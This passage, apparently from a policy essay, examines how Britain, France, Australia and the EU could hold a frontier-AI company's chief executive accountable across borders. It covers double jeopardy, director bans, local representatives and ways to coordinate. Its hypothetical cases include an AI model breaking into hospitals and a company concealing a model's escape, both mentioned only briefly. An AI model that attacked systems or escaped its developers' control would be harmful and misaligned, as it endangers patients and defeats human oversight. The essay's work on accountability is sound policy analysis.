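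The EU is the main exception. Once a court in one member state has finally convicted or acquitted someone, other member states cannot try that person for the same facts, even if they name the offence differently. After a conviction, this protection generally applies only if the person has served the sentence, is serving it, or can no longer be made to serve it. If a French court sentenced the chief executive but she stayed in California and did not serve the sentence, the conviction would not protect her from prosecution in Germany.

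Some regulators' fines also count. In 2023 the EU's highest court considered a €5m Italian fine on Volkswagen over its diesel emissions. Germany had already collected €1bn from the company, and the court held that Italy could not normally keep its fine if both penalties were criminal in nature and punished the same facts.

The outcome is less clear when one decision harms people in several countries. Suppose the model had also broken into a hospital in Munich. The chief executive would argue that there was only one launch, and a German prosecutor would reply that the French court had never considered the patients in Munich. In a 2022 case about a sugar cartel, the same EU court held that Austria could still act if an earlier German decision had not dealt with the cartel's effects in Austria. If judges applied that approach to her, she could face a second trial.

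Britain, France and Australia have no such arrangement with one another. French courts do not treat a foreign verdict as final if part of the crime took place in France, as the death in Lyon did. In 2018 France's highest criminal court upheld a conviction of the oil trader Vitol, which had already pleaded guilty in New York over the same Iraqi oil programme. English courts can accept a foreign verdict as final, but in the 1980s they let prosecutors try a man whom an Italian court had convicted in his absence, because he had never been in real danger of serving the Italian sentence. An executive who stays away from her trial in one country may therefore lose her protection against a second trial in another.

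Prosecutors mostly handle overlapping cases by negotiating. In 2020 Airbus agreed to pay about €3.6bn over bribery, of which France took roughly €2.1bn, Britain €1bn and the United States €0.5bn. Since 2018 the US Justice Department has told its lawyers to consider what a company is paying other authorities for the same misconduct.

A prison sentence is much harder to divide, so one country usually has to let another prosecute first, and the suspect may try to influence which one does. Tom Hayes, a trader accused of rigging a benchmark interest rate, faced charges in America and Britain. He has said he confessed to British investigators so that they would charge him and he could avoid extradition to America. A London jury convicted him in 2015, American prosecutors dropped their case in 2022, and the UK Supreme Court quashed his conviction in 2025. If that is why he confessed, the threat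 of prosecution in two countries made the evidence against him less reliable.

### How far each penalty reaches

Prison is the most frightening penalty, but a foreign country can imprison an executive who stays at home only if her home country extradites her. A country that fines her can normally collect only from what she owns there.

Damages can often be enforced in more countries than fines can. California's courts will generally enforce a foreign award of damages if the foreign court had jurisdiction over the defendant and gave her a fair hearing. The hospital in Lyon might therefore be able to collect damages from her in San Francisco even if the French state could not collect a fine. A government that wants its law to have effect abroad could make it easier for victims to sue executives personally, for example by letting victims rely on a regulator's findings.

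A country can enforce a disqualification without American help, because the ban takes effect through companies and people in that country. The executive keeps her money and her freedom, and how much of her job she loses depends on which companies the ban covers.

### What a ban forbids

A British ban stops a person from running a company without a court's permission. Under the *Company Directors Disqualification Act 1986*, "company" includes any foreign company that a British court could wind up. Courts require a sufficient connection with Britain before winding up a foreign company. *Director disqualification sanctions*, the government's guidance on a related kind of ban, gives doing business or having assets in Britain as examples of such a connection. The Insolvency Service's *Effect of disqualification and bankruptcy restrictions overseas* (2008) advises that a banned person may still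 run a company with no British connection.

On that reading, a British ban would forbid the chief executive to keep running her Delaware company, because the company sells models in Britain. She might ignore the ban. Disobeying it carries up to two years in prison, but the United States would probably not extradite her for that. Section 15 would also make her personally liable for debts the company takes on while she manages it illegally. This liability matters little as long as the company pays its own debts, but it could ruin her if the company collapsed after a disaster.

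People in Britain would find the ban much harder to ignore. Section 15 also applies to anyone who helps manage a company and acts on the instructions of someone they know to be banned, unless a court has given permission. The directors of her British subsidiary would risk having to pay its debts themselves if they kept following her instructions. They could still face that risk if she passed her instructions through a colleague and they knew the instructions came from her.

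The Act can also apply to a founder who holds no formal post. A court can ban someone for up to 15 years if a director was following that person's instructions, but it must first ban the director for unfitness. The founder can therefore be banned only if the British authorities were willing to pursue the director.

An Australian ban stops a person from taking part in decisions about the whole or a substantial part of a corporation's business, or from giving instructions to directors who usually follow such instructions, according to the Corporations Act on AustLII, a free legal database. For a foreign company, section 206H limits the ban to conduct connected with its business or acts in Australia. The chief executive could therefore keep her job in San Francisco but would have to leave Australian decisions to someone else. That would be harder for a worldwide launch than for opening an office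 in Sydney, because whoever decided whether to include Australia in the launch would know what she wanted.

The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, also provides for temporary bans on executives, but only from managing the company that broke the rules.

### When one country accepts another's findings

Under section 5A of the British Act, a minister can ask a court to impose a ban of up to 15 years on someone convicted abroad. The offence must concern the management of a company and correspond to a serious offence in Britain. If a French court convicted the chief executive of involuntary manslaughter, her lawyers would probably argue that the offences did not correspond, since British manslaughter by negligence requires gross negligence.

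Australia goes further. Under the 2001 text on AustLII, a foreign conviction automatically disqualifies a person if the offence is punishable by more than 12 months in prison. The ban lasts five years from conviction, or from release if the person was imprisoned. Colin Biggers & Paisley's *Five year disqualification period set aside by court* describes how Colin Ryan received such a ban after committing offences while running a New Zealand finance company, and later persuaded a Queensland court to let him manage an Australian corporation.

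Automatic recognition of foreign convictions is risky because nobody has to check whether the trial was fair. If a Russian court convicted Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, in his absence, the Australian rule as worded would ban him from managing a company in Australia unless a court there gave him permission. The British rule is safer because a minister has to apply for a ban and a judge has to agree.

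Australian law gives foreign bans less weight than foreign convictions. The *Corporations Amendment (No. 1) Act 2009* added a rule that a foreign court's ban counts automatically. It also added section 206EAA, which lets ASIC ask an Australian court to impose its own ban on someone banned in any other way under foreign law. But both rules apply only to countries listed in regulations, and New Zealand is the only one listed, so a British or French ban has no effect under either.

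Section 5A does not cover foreign bans, but Part 40 of the Companies Act 2006 lets ministers cover them through regulations, which Parliament must approve. The regulations could make foreign bans apply automatically or leave each case to a court.

EU countries have gone furthest in recognising one another's bans on serving as a company director. Directive 2019/1151 requires each member state to be able to take other member states' bans into account. States are allowed but not required to refuse to let a person become a director while another member state's ban is in force, according to Better Regulation's *Article 13i Disqualified directors*. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/2244*, their company registers exchange information about bans imposed by courts and other authorities.

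Luxembourg's company register must reject a director who is banned in another EU country, according to A&O Shearman's *Disqualified executives*. If the register discovers the ban later, the company has 30 days to deal with the problem before the register refers the case to the public prosecutor. Many technology companies run their European business through a subsidiary in an EU country, so a French ban could remove the chief executive from boards outside France.

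The table follows four possible findings against her from one country to another.

| Finding | Effect in Britain | Effect in Australia | Effect in other EU countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| French conviction | A court may ban her for up to 15 years if Britain has a corresponding offence | Automatic five-year ban if the offence carries more than 12 months in prison | They may take it into account |
| French ban | None under section 5A | None under the two 2009 rules | They may refuse to let her become a director; Luxembourg must |
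| British ban | Applies directly | None under the two 2009 rules | None under the directive |
| Australian ban after a civil case | None under section 5A | Applies directly | None under the directive |

The table omits the United States because it has no general rule that gives effect to foreign bans. Delaware law would let her keep running the company even if all three countries had banned her.

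### Local representatives

Some countries make it easier to enforce their rules against foreign companies by requiring them to keep someone in the country. Brazil and India have used such rules against social media companies. The EU's AI Act requires foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU. The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, allows the authorities to hold a company's representative liable.

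There is a good case for having a company representative. The authorities know where to send an order, a court can question the representative about what happened to it, and the company cannot claim that the order never arrived. The representative may also have enough standing inside the company to persuade its leaders to take a foreign regulator seriously.

New Zealand connects residence to enforcement more carefully than most countries. A New Zealand company needs a director who lives in New Zealand, or one who lives in an "enforcement country" and is also a director of a company registered in that country. International Tax Review's *New Zealand* explains that a country qualifies only if it has agreed to enforce certain New Zealand fines, and that Australia was the only one when the article was written. The required director can therefore live abroad if New Zealand can still collect a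 fine from her.

Critics object that these rules turn junior staff into hostages for decisions made abroad. If X's Brazilian staff were as powerless as the company claimed, the threat to arrest one of them could influence Elon Musk only through his concern for them. A company can also pay someone to take the legal risk. If somebody in Sydney would accept it for an extra $2m a year, a company that expects to save $300m by avoiding a launch delay could easily afford to pay them, and its chief executive would still be safe in California.

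Lawmakers can keep most of the benefit by punishing representatives only for their own conduct. A representative should have to pass on orders promptly, answer truthfully and keep records, but she should not be liable for a launch she had no power to stop. If the company ignored an order, she could clear herself by naming the person who refused to obey it. Under a similar rule in the AI Act, a representative who has reason to think the provider is breaking its obligations must resign and tell the EU's AI Office why. This protects the representative and warns the regulator, although a company could respond by hiring someone who asks fewer questions.

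### The options for coordination

Governments could agree on common rules, divide up the work, or accept one another's decisions. Most of this does not require a treaty.

| Option | Main cost | Does it need a treaty? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared minimum standard of conduct | Slow negotiations, and a risk that the most reluctant country sets the level | No, if each country puts the standard into its own law |
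| Lead supervisor | Other countries depend on its competence and goodwill | Yes, if they must defer to it; no, for informal cooperation |
| Mutual recognition of bans | Unfair decisions can spread | No, unless a country wants a guarantee that others will recognise its bans |
| Credit for penalties paid elsewhere | Courts must compare different kinds of penalty | No |
| Market access conditional on a named senior executive | Companies may leave small markets, and their home government may retaliate | No, though existing trade agreements may limit it |

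A shared standard could build on existing law. Blycha and colleagues cite Australian, British and Delaware authorities together to support the claim that directors must inform themselves and maintain systems that report serious risks. But Delaware's requirement of bad faith differs greatly from Britain's test of reasonable care.

Countries would find it easier to agree on a few specific acts, such as launching a model without a required test, concealing an escape or lying to a regulator. If each country made the same act a crime, extradition would be easier too. Bank regulators already work in a similar way. The Basel Committee sets standards, which have no legal force until its members write them into their own rules.

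A lead supervisor would spare the executive several parallel investigations, but choosing one would be contentious. Under the EU's data protection law, Ireland leads many cases against American technology companies because they have their European headquarters there. In 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2bn over data transfers to the United States. It had not wanted to impose a fine, but its European counterparts overruled it.

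The United States would be the obvious lead country for most frontier AI companies, but its refusal to help France investigate Musk shows why other countries might not want to depend on it. They could still ask one country to lead in collecting evidence while each kept its own power to punish. That would reduce the risk that testimony compelled in one country ruins another's case. Securities regulators already share evidence under a memorandum that is not a treaty.

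Recognising foreign bans is relatively easy because a country can do it alone. Australia could add Britain and France to the list of countries whose bans it recognises by changing a regulation. Part 40 of Britain's Companies Act offers a sensible model for safeguards. Regulations under it can direct a court to consider whether the conduct would have led to a ban in Britain and whether it would have been lawful there. This would protect someone banned by a foreign government for publishing criticism. Recognition would have little effect on a founder who stays at her Delaware company, but it would matter to a chief security officer who hoped to work in London or Sydney.

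Credit addresses the problem of penalties that add up. In the earlier example, the chief executive gained $20m by skipping a safety repair. Suppose Britain, France and Australia each have a one-in-five chance of catching her, and each sets a $100m penalty to cancel her gain on average. If one country's findings lead the other two to punish her as well, she faces a one-in-five chance of paying $300m. The average penalty is then $60m, three times what is needed. With full credit, she pays $100m in total if caught, and the average falls to $20m. Credit would also cut the average penalty by two-thirds for a careful executive who fears a wrong verdict.

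Credit also has an advantage over an international double jeopardy rule. A home government could try to protect its executive by fining her $1m and closing the case. Under a strict double jeopardy rule, no other country could then punish her for the same facts, but with credit France could still impose the remaining $99m of a $100m fine. Courts should count only what she paid herself, since a Delaware company may have reimbursed her. They would also need a way to compare a fine with a ban or time in prison. Germany already leaves that comparison to its judges, who must give credit for a foreign punishment the person has undergone for the same offence.

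Making market access depend on a named senior executive would do the most to ensure that rules reach the person with real power and not only a local representative. Before selling a frontier model in Australia, a company would have to name whoever could stop the launch, wherever that person lived. The executive would agree in writing to accept legal documents, answer questions, submit to the Australian courts and refuse reimbursement for any penalty. If the executive broke the agreement, Australia could suspend sales of the model until the company named someone else with the same authority.

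An American court might still refuse to collect an Australian penalty, despite her signature, so Australia would have to rely mainly on the threat to sales. It could make the penalty easier to collect by requiring her to deposit some of her own money there in advance. The deposit would deter a salaried executive more than a billionaire. It would also give her a strong personal reason to keep the model out of Australia, so it would have to be small enough for a careful executive to accept.

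The condition is weak in a small market because a company can escape it by leaving. Australia, Britain and the EU could gain leverage by adopting the same condition and suspending sales together. Each could do this through its own law, but each would have to trust the others not to make an exception if the company offered to build a data centre in their territory.
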